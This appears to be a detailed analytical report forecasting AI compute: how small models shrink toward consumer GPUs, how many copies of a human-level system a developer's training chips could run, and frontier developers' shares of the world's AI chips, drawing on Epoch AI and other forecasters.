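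A very small model can match a larger one on one test and score far below it on another. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from the year before. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, while o1-mini scored 74%. Matching a larger model on a single test is therefore not enough to show that a small model can do a wide range of work.

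### What runs on one card in 2026

The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, reads 1.8 terabytes a second and lists for $1,999, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026). Its 16-bit speed of 2.1×10^14 FLOP/s is twice what Byrnes considered enough and a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

The AI Bench reports that models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, such as Qwen 3.6-27B, fit comfortably at 4 bits per parameter. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 19 gigabytes and generates about 61 tokens a second, more than seven times as fast as a person thinks. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 40 gigabytes and doesn't fit.

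The 32-billion-parameter model leaves 13 gigabytes for the KV cache. That would hold about 370,000 tokens if each took as much memory as in Kimi K2.6, but only about 10,000 if each took as much as in Dean's example. The card's usefulness for long projects therefore depends heavily on how well the model compresses its KV cache.

### Test scores and long work

These comparisons don't show whether a small model can do a job that takes a person a week. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their real lag may be longer than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be because people running private benchmarks often use open models through outside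 companies, whose versions may perform worse.

The open-weight lag also depends on the task. It is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, the open model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60.

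Long tasks may also need a system that keeps learning. Byrnes expects human-level AI to update its parameters as it works, which takes more memory than running a fixed model. If so, a card that can barely hold the model would be too small.

### Choosing a hardware floor

Estimates of the minimum hardware needed on the day the first system appears should use the memory its actual weights require, rather than the brain estimates. For the reference model, that minimum is nine H100 servers or 27 GB200 chips. It should fall later as smaller models reach the same capability.

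An RTX 5090 can hold about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits with some memory to spare, so the reference model would have to shrink 200-fold to fit. That would take 2.3 years at Puri's rate of tenfold a year, or about 1.6 years at the rate from GPT-4 to Gemma 2. Both rates come from test scores, so for professional work it is safer to assume a tenfold reduction every two years.

| Smallest hardware | Size of weights | Time to match test scores | Time to match professional work |
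|---|---|---|---|
| Nine H100 servers | 5 terabytes | None | None |
| One H100 server | 500 gigabytes | 1 year | 2 years |
| One H100 | 50 gigabytes | 2 years | 4 years |
| One RTX 5090 | 25 gigabytes | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

The slower rate is a judgement based on the private tests, since nobody has measured how fast the hardware needed for long projects is shrinking. Byrnes's three years falls between the two estimates for a single card, although he was predicting a better algorithm and a more capable system. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but that figure is for training and shouldn't be used to lower this floor.

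These times assume that people can start compressing the model immediately. The developer's own engineers can, and they have a strong reason to, because a smaller model costs less to run. Outsiders would have to wait for access to the original model's outputs before distilling it.

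## Counting the copies a developer's chips could run

The chips that train the reference system could run about 14 million copies of it, if each copy processed 10 tokens a second and the chips ran as efficiently as they had in training. Chips usually run a finished model less efficiently than they train it, and at a more realistic efficiency they could run about 3.6 million copies. If the system also needed as many tokens for an hour of human work as GPT-5 sometimes does, the same chips would do the work of only about 130,000 people. Published estimates range even more widely, from tens of thousands to billions, mainly because forecasters count different chips and disagree about how many tokens it takes to match one worker.

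### From training compute to copies

When a training run ends, the developer can switch its chips to running the model. The number of copies they can run depends on how much data the model learned from and how long the training took. Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, so if the run lasts T seconds, the chips deliver 6ND ÷ T FLOP/s. A copy that processes r tokens a second needs 2N × r FLOP/s. Dividing the supply by the need gives:

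copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2N × r) = 3D ÷ (T × r)

The number of parameters cancels out. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation to run, but training it on the same data in the same time would also have required ten times as many chips. The factor of 3 remains because training on a token takes three times as much computation as producing one.

The reference run has 417 trillion training tokens and lasts 8.64 million seconds. For copies that process 10 tokens a second:

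3 × 4.17×10^14 ÷ (8.64×10^6 × 10) ≈ 14.5 million copies

A longer training run lowers the number of copies, because the developer needs fewer chips. If the reference run took 200 days instead of 100, the developer would have half as many chips and could run 7.2 million copies.

Model size cancels out of the count only when the copies run on the same chips that trained the model. A fixed set of chips can always run more copies of a smaller model. Epoch AI imagined running Kimi K2.6 on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. If every rack of 72 chips generated 400,000 tokens a second, as Epoch AI estimated for the GB200, the total would be about 19 billion tokens a second, enough for 1.9 billion copies at 10 tokens a second. The reference model has 62 times as many active parameters, and a GB200 rack running it generates only about a hundredth as many tokens a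 second.

The formula can give too few copies when a developer uses a lot of reinforcement learning. In the formula, 3D stands for the number of tokens the chips could have produced with the computation used for training. In the reference case that is 5×10^27 ÷ 4×10^12, or 1.25×10^15 tokens. If the developer discards nine out of ten attempts in reinforcement learning, each token the model learns from takes 26N FLOP instead of 6N. If half of the reference run's computation went to this kind of training, the model would learn from only about 256 trillion tokens, and the formula would give 8.9 million copies, although the chips could still run 14.5 million. When the mix of training is unknown, it is safer to calculate the number of tokens the chips could have produced by dividing the total training FLOP by 2N.

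### Lower utilisation in use

Chips achieve less of their peak speed when they run a model than when they train it. When Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate in 2025, it assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30%, based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. At 10% utilisation, a quarter of the rate in training, the reference chips could run 3.6 million copies, each generating 10 tokens a second.

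A calculation based on memory capacity gives nearly the same answer. The reference cluster has the processing power of about 8,000 GB200 racks, and each rack can hold 336 copies of the reference model writing 12 tokens a second. Together the racks would run 2.7 million copies and write about 32 million tokens a second, enough for 3.2 million copies at 10 tokens a second. At that total rate, the chips use 9% of their peak speed. But the result depends on each copy needing only 25 gigabytes of working memory. With 262,000 tokens of context and no better compression, the same racks would hold about 200,000 copies.

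Reinforcement learning changes this estimate too, because it also runs at low utilisation. If half of the reference run's computation were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, finishing in 100 days would take about 3.6 million H100e instead of 1.45 million. Those chips could run 9 million copies at 10% utilisation. A developer that trains this way has to pay for more chips, but can then use them to run more copies.

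The number of copies also depends on the type of chip. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300, made up half of the peak computing power of all the AI chips ever sold but 73% of the capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. For the same peak speed, they therefore support about 2.7 times as many agents as other chips do. Estimates of the advantage differ widely. In Epoch AI's index, one GB300 counts as eight H200s for this work. Nvidia, which makes both, reports benchmark results in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran 1.4, a 41-fold difference. Converting one chip into another can therefore put a forecast off by a factor of five, even before the forecaster makes any assumption about workers.

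### How many tokens make a worker

People type about 52 words a minute and read about 238. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute for thinking, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Davidson used 10 tokens a second, or 600 a minute, which he considered a reasonable overestimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks.

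All of these estimates treat a token from the model as worth the same as a token from a person. Epoch AI instead estimates how many tokens GPT-5 needs to do an hour of a programmer's work, and its range is 100,000 to a million.

| Standard for one worker | Tokens per second | Workers at 40% utilisation | Workers at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 125 million | 31 million |
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 1.7 | 87 million | 22 million |
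| Reading | 5.3 | 27 million | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 8.4 | 17 million | 4.3 million |
| Davidson's total | 10 | 14 million | 3.6 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 28 | 5.2 million | 1.3 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 278 | 520,000 | 130,000 |

The standards based on how many tokens the model itself uses are the better guide, because an employer wants finished tasks. But they come from software tasks, and other work may need more or fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, so Epoch AI combined both kinds of standard in its estimate.

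Another way to allow for the difference is a factor called capabilities per token. If a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, the factor is 0.001 and the chips support a thousandth as many workers. The factor therefore has to multiply the available compute:

workers = compute × capabilities per token ÷ compute per copy

This formula has been published with the factor in the divisor, next to the compute per copy. That reverses its effect, so a model whose tokens are worth a thousandth of a person's would supply 1,000 times as many workers. An estimate that already uses a measured number of tokens per task doesn't need the factor, because including it would count the same inefficiency twice.

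Raw token counts overstate how much work deployed AI agents do. DeepSeek's Harness, an application for running AI agents, used about 92 trillion tokens a day in early November 2026, or 60 million for each of its 1.54 million daily users, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*. At 240,000 tokens per working day, that would equal the work of about 380 million people, or 250 for every user.

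Much of this is probably text that the agents had read before. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, come from cached prompts. If the same share applies to Harness, each user accounts for about 9 million new tokens a day. That is close to the 8 million that the high end of Epoch AI's range implies for eight hours of work. However, one user may run several agents, and the estimate combines data from two different services.

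If an hour of human work took 14 million tokens, the reference model would cost $350 an hour, and its training chips would support only about 9,300 workers at 10% utilisation.

### Counting by the brain

A forecaster can avoid counting tokens by assuming that an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the reference chips could run about 580,000 workers at the utilisation they achieved in training, or 145,000 at 10%. At Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, both numbers are ten times higher. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the number at training utilisation falls from 58 million to 5,800.

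The brain-based count at 10% utilisation is close to the lowest number in the table of token standards, but only by coincidence. At 278 tokens a second, the reference model uses 1.1×10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. A model of another size would use a different amount of compute at that speed, so the two counts could be far apart.

The two methods give very different estimates for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025, which would support roughly 100,000 brains. Its token-based estimate was 7 million workers. Epoch AI described the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller, but the difference between these two estimates is about 70-fold.

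The gap arises because GPT-5 is small. If Epoch AI's guess of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token is right, GPT-5 can write at the speed of human thought with 1/1,200 to 1/200 of the brain's computation. But it can't do everything a person can, so a human-level system may need more. The brain-based count is most useful to forecasters who expect the first such system to be much larger than today's models or very different from them. For a language model of known size, the token-based count rests on better evidence.

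### Forecasts from the training run

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He divided the total training computation by the amount one copy uses in a year. The usual method divides the chips' computing speed by the speed one copy needs. For a 100-day training run, the usual method gives 3.65 times as many simultaneous copies, because the chips do in 100 days the computation that Karnofsky spreads over a year.

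Karnofsky's number is high because he assumed a very large training run. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10^31 FLOP, which is Cotra's short-horizon median and 2,000 times the reference run. At the same rate, the reference run's computation would support about 160,000 copies for a year.

Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it. He assumed that the training run took 3×10^25 FLOP and 115 days, and that it used 20 tokens for each parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended. That implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, for which the formula 3D ÷ (T × r) gives 300,000 copies. He also assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. Since the number of copies grows in proportion to the data, there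 would be 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

Aschenbrenner expected that a developer could run many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and could soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat as models improved, noting that OpenAI's prices had not risen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On that assumption, the number of copies grows in proportion to training compute. If a training run used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, there would be 10,000 times as many copies, compared with 100 times as many under Davidson's assumption.

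The evidence since then favours Aschenbrenner on computation per token. If a tenth of GPT-4's parameters were active, it needed about as much computation per token as GPT-5 does. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so it uses more tokens for each task. Some of the computation that Davidson expected in larger models has gone into this longer reasoning, which Aschenbrenner's standard of 100 tokens a minute does not account for.

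Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expected the cluster that trained such a system to run millions of copies by about 2027, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If human speed is 10 tokens a second, a million copies would need 100 million tokens a second at the low end of that range and a billion at the high end. The reference chips could produce 145 million at training utilisation but only 36 million at 10% utilisation. Amodei's number of copies is therefore plausible for a cluster of this size, but his speeds would require many more chips or a model that needs much less compute per token than the reference system.

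Dean expected such an improvement. He forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. By speed alone, they would equal 50 million people. Together they would write about 670 million tokens a second, 18 times what the reference cluster produces at 10% utilisation. The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency by then and on chips designed specially for inference.

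Forecasters have also tried holding the ratio between training computation and computation per token constant. For GPT-3 the ratio was about 900 billion to one. With a 100-day run and 10 tokens a second, this gives about 10,000 copies, however large the training run. The ratio is 3D, or three times the number of training tokens, and GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, so fixing the ratio means assuming that later models learn from no more data than GPT-3 did. Developers now use far more data, so this method is a poor guide.

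Starting from actual use gives an estimate at the other extreme. ChatGPT was producing perhaps 9 million tokens a second in 2024, enough for 900,000 workers at Davidson's rate. Scaling that up in proportion to training compute, while holding the compute per token fixed, gives about 210 million workers for a run the size of the reference case. This estimate is too high if a more capable model uses more compute per token or needs more tokens for each job.

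Attempts to combine such methods have produced estimates from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers. Averaging across methods and years doesn't help much, because the largest estimates dominate the result. In one set of calculations, removing the ten highest and ten lowest estimates reduced the average from 2.8 billion to 61 million.

### Counts from real fleets

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and that 44% of them were running models, with the rest used for training and experiments. It calculated that the chips running models could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, based on their speed and the likely size of GPT-5. It then estimated actual output from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, that came to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the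 two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Dividing this by 240,000 tokens, the equivalent of a person's thinking in an eight-hour day, gives 80 million workers. Using the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 would need for eight hours of programming instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI stressed that these workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them.

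The smaller numbers in this calculation deserve more weight for professional work, because they are based on the tokens a task actually takes. They are also closer to the reference case. At the same standards and 10% utilisation, the reference chips would supply between 130,000 and 1.3 million workers at any moment, or three times as many if each person works eight hours a day, as Epoch AI assumes. OpenAI's fleet would supply more workers with fewer chips because GPT-5 is much smaller than the reference model.

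01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that global compute could support 6.8 million digital employees, fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for one company. But it assumed they would be much more productive than people at some kinds of work, and equated their output of code and documents with that of 68 million to 680 million humans.

In an October 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, Li and Bye conclude that the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. They converted the projected shipments into a number of GB300 chips and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run. The estimate covers hardware for the whole world, and delays in building data centres could hold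 some of it up. It also assumes that all of the hardware runs agents, but developers will want to keep some for training.

Li and Bye's central estimate is that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Epoch AI treats nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. That is 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models.

If the DeepSeek calculation used about 57.5 agents per GB300, the rate in the benchmark NVIDIA reported, the projected hardware would amount to 33 million GB300s, and each would run one to five agents using frontier models. The reference cluster is equivalent to about 580,000 GB200 chips. If each of these ran as many agents as a GB300, the cluster would run between 600,000 and 3 million agents. The calculation from rack memory gives 2.7 million copies, near the top of that range.

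| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The training run's computation | A copy running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | GPT-4's training chips | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The first AGI developer's inference chips | 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million |
| Amodei, 2024 | A training cluster of about 2027 | A copy at 10–100 times human speed | Millions |
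| Dean, 2025 | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | A person's eight-hour day | 7 million (400,000–300 million) |
| 01.me, March 2026 | The world's compute | A digital employee | 6.8 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The world's memory shipments through 2027 | A continuous agent session | 33–171 million |

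These numbers can't be compared directly. A million of Dean's copies would do far more than a million of Davidson's, and we can infer little about what one developer could run from the world's chips in 2027. The most useful estimates for the first developer start from its own chips and the tokens a finished task requires.

### Hours and demand

An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Li and Bye therefore count each frontier agent as 4.2 full-time workers, for a total of 140 million to 700 million. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same hardware ran the cheaper model nonstop, it would provide as many working hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

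By the same conversion, the reference system's 3.6 million copies equal about 15 million full-time workers, and the low count of 130,000 equals about 550,000. The conversion is valid only for estimates of how many agents run at once. Epoch AI got its 7 million by dividing a full day's tokens by what a person uses in eight hours, so multiplying it by 4.2 would count most of the extra hours twice.

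There must also be enough work for the agents to do. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' annualised revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many of the agents will have no work. A developer can find work for them more easily if it has its own research to automate than if it depends on customers.

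### Speed and uneven skills

How many people one copy can replace depends on the task. 01.me estimates that agents produce 10 to 100 times as much as a person when writing code and documents, but expects them to be no faster than people, and perhaps slower, at operating ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of tasks and people 72.4%. But agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task, and steps take longer as the task goes on.

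A single average is therefore misleading when an employer can choose which tasks to give the AI. If half the copies write code ten times as fast as a person and half operate old accounting software at half a person's speed, they average just over five workers each, but the company's accounting is slow. The copies have the most effect on work made up almost entirely of tasks they do well. In a job that mixes both kinds of task, the slower part soon takes up most of the time. Even if the AI writes code instantly, a programmer who spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings saves less than half the day, because someone has to check the code.

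An agent may also have to wait for a test to finish, a website to load or a manager to approve its plan. It uses hardly any processing power while it waits, but the operator has to either store its working memory or recompute it afterwards. Counts based on tokens can therefore overstate how much work gets done in a day, even when the chips can produce that many tokens.

### Limits on dividing the work

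A million copies can't always do in a day what one copy would do in a million days, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a fraction s of a project has to happen in sequence and n equal workers share the rest, the time it takes compared with one worker is:

time = s + (1 − s) ÷ n

If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, even 14 million copies can't finish the project more than 100 times as fast as one copy. If 10% does, the limit is 10 times as fast. Faster copies raise the limit because they also shorten the sequential part. A million copies at 50 times human speed could finish the project with 1% sequential work up to 5,000 times as fast as one person.

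The formula leaves out the work of coordination. Somebody has to divide the project, explain each part, settle conflicts and put the results together, and this takes more effort as the parts become smaller. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that this could delay a technological singularity, a period of runaway technical progress, even with automated research and millions of virtual researchers. He calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work "parallelization technology", and says models of an intelligence explosion leave it out. If he is right, forecasts in which the pace of research doubles whenever the number of copies doubles will predict progress that is too fast.

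Copies of one model have some advantages over human teams. Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers could learn from their jobs and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do and could then quickly pick up missing skills. This depends on continual learning, which current systems still largely lack.

Even the low counts are large compared with the AI industry. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier developers at about 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. The reference system's 130,000 workers would outnumber them 13 to one. At 14 million tokens per human hour, the 9,300 workers would roughly equal the existing staff in number. Those workers might still speed up research a good deal if they were good at the tasks that hold human researchers back, but they would have to share the same chips with experiments.

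## Working out the developer's share of the world's AI compute

The chips that train the reference system would be part of its developer's fleet. A company able to pay for the whole research programme would have about 6 million H100e in late 2026, roughly 14% to 18% of the AI computing power running in the world. About half of the fleet would serve customers, and a few per cent would run the developer's own AI agents. The developer could move chips from customers to its agents, but it would lose about $28 billion to $98 billion a year in revenue for each million H100e it moved.

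### Counting the world's chips

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so researchers estimate them from company accounts. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing products that the company reports each quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price to estimate how many were sold. To convert chips into H100e, it compares each model's 8-bit speed with that of an H100. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. Most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so using 16-bit speeds instead would rarely change the result.

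Nvidia has given two figures that test this method. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its Hopper estimate was too high and its Blackwell estimate too low, so the model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

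The evidence for other chipmakers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one company disclosure, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

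By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the total were as uncertain as its parts, it would lie between 13 million and 30 million. The actual range is probably narrower, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total and its disclosures roughly agree with Epoch's model.

Some of those chips were not yet running, because it takes time to build them into servers, ship the servers and install them. Overheating problems delayed many GB200 racks for months in early 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which favours the higher figure.

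The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100e shipped in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5x a year, as they have since 2024, cumulative sales would have reached about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and would reach 53 million by the end of December. With the same installation times, 33 million to 42 million would be running at the end of 2026.

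Broadcom's shipments are a partial check on the extrapolation. Broadcom delivered TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The extrapolation implies total sales of 9 million H100e that quarter, of which Google's part would be 1.9 million if it kept its 22% share from late 2025. But Nvidia's sales could have grown more slowly, since it had not recorded any revenue from its next generation of chips by July, according to Epoch AI.

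Surveys of data centres are more reliable for individual sites but miss much of the total. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The sales count leaves out the small numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also includes retired chips, but these are few because most of the stock is new.

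A count of chips is easy to mistake for a count of H100e. In July 2026 the New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*, reported that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. A modern chip has the computing power of several H100s, so those chips had far more computing power than the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. But most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, but a large share of those chips choose which ads and posts to show people. Google also rents chips to other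 companies.

Rental arrangements can change quickly. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis, which its AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), kept for its own use until May 2026. SpaceX then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October. Adding up companies' chips requires counting them either by owner or by user, since otherwise a chip that Google rents to Anthropic would be counted twice.

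Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two estimates of how much compute OpenAI uses. The first starts from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips matched what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew, and used each chip's power draw to convert the gigawatts into 1.74 million H100e. The second, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud computing spending, gave 1.64 million.

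The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI thinks about half of that powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less calculation per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing in 2025 as OpenAI did, which suggests it had less capacity than OpenAI said, though its chips may have been cheaper or it may have added most of them late in the year.

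For Google and Meta, the hard part is deciding how much of the company's fleet its AI lab gets. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI compute went to the cloud business in 2025. Some of that also ran Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million H100e running × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

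The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right and the cloud business took half, only a tenth was left for consumer Gemini, advertising, search and everything else. Epoch AI considers the two claims hard to reconcile. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets about half of the company's running chips, but the true share could be from a third to four fifths.

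| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

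The estimates come from Epoch AI's September 2026 release, and the shares are its medians divided by 16 million and 12 million. In May, Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used around 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The newer figures give 22% to 30% for those three and 38% to 51% for all five developers. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, and AI for images, robotics and biology. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers.

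OpenAI's share also depends on whether to include the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably doesn't control them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, so its total includes them.

### The AI 2027 forecast so far

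Dean's April 2025 forecast covered both the world's chips and the share each developer would use. For illustration, he treated OpenAI as the leading company.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Estimate from later data |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 53 million sold, 33–42 million running |
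| Leading company, average for 2025 | 1 million | 0.9 million |
| Leading company, average for 2026 | 4 million | 3.2–3.8 million |
| xAI, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.6 million |

The averages assume steady growth during each year. The 2026 average also assumes that OpenAI's fleet triples or quadruples, as Epoch AI's evidence suggests.

Dean counted chips as available once they were made, so sales are the closest comparison to his estimates. He came near the right total for 2025 partly because two errors cancelled out. He thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. The stock then tripled in 2025, while he had expected it to roughly double. If sales follow their trend through December, the stock at the end of 2026 will be about a third above his forecast.

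Dean expected each of the two or three largest developers to use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. In his detailed projection, OpenAI has 20%, Google's AGI work 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI work 6%. OpenAI had about 9% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, the same share he expected the leading company to have around then. If its fleet kept quadrupling every year while the world's tripled, its share would reach about 15% by the end of 2027, the low end of his range. OpenAI's own forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also fits Dean's projection of about 10 gigawatts for the leading company.

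Dean was furthest off on xAI. He expected it to spend $30 billion on servers in 2025 and keep all of its chips for itself. It ended the year with less than half the compute he projected, and SpaceX now rents some of xAI's chips to competitors. His forecast for Google may also prove too high. He expected Google to devote 90% of its compute to developing AGI by the end of 2027, but it plans to give just over half of its AI compute to the cloud business in 2026. DeepMind could reach 90% only if Gemini took over most of the compute Google rents to outsiders.

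### How a developer divides its compute

Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e in October 2025, with 44% of them serving users. Growth could account for most of the rise to 1.74 million by December, because a fleet growing 4.5x a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, would go from 1.1 million to 1.6 million in three months. The two estimates also use different methods.

Over all of 2025, OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between customers and research, at about $8 billion each. In 2024, research took a larger share, about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and other internal work in early 2026, at least two thirds by Tom's Hardware's estimate.

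Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Those runs made up about 7% of its total cloud computing spending that year. Dean had estimated that training runs took 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but he included attempts at models that OpenAI might never release.

| Use within the leading company | Dean's forecast for 2025 | Dean's forecast for late 2027 |
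|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 3% | 6% |
| Monitoring other AI models | 2% | 4% |

Dean called this breakdown a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and it underestimated how much compute customers would use in 2025. His late-2027 column assumes that AI has taken over most AI research. In that case the developer would have plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas, so he expected it to use more chips for experiments and only a small share to run the agents.

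### What the AI gets to use

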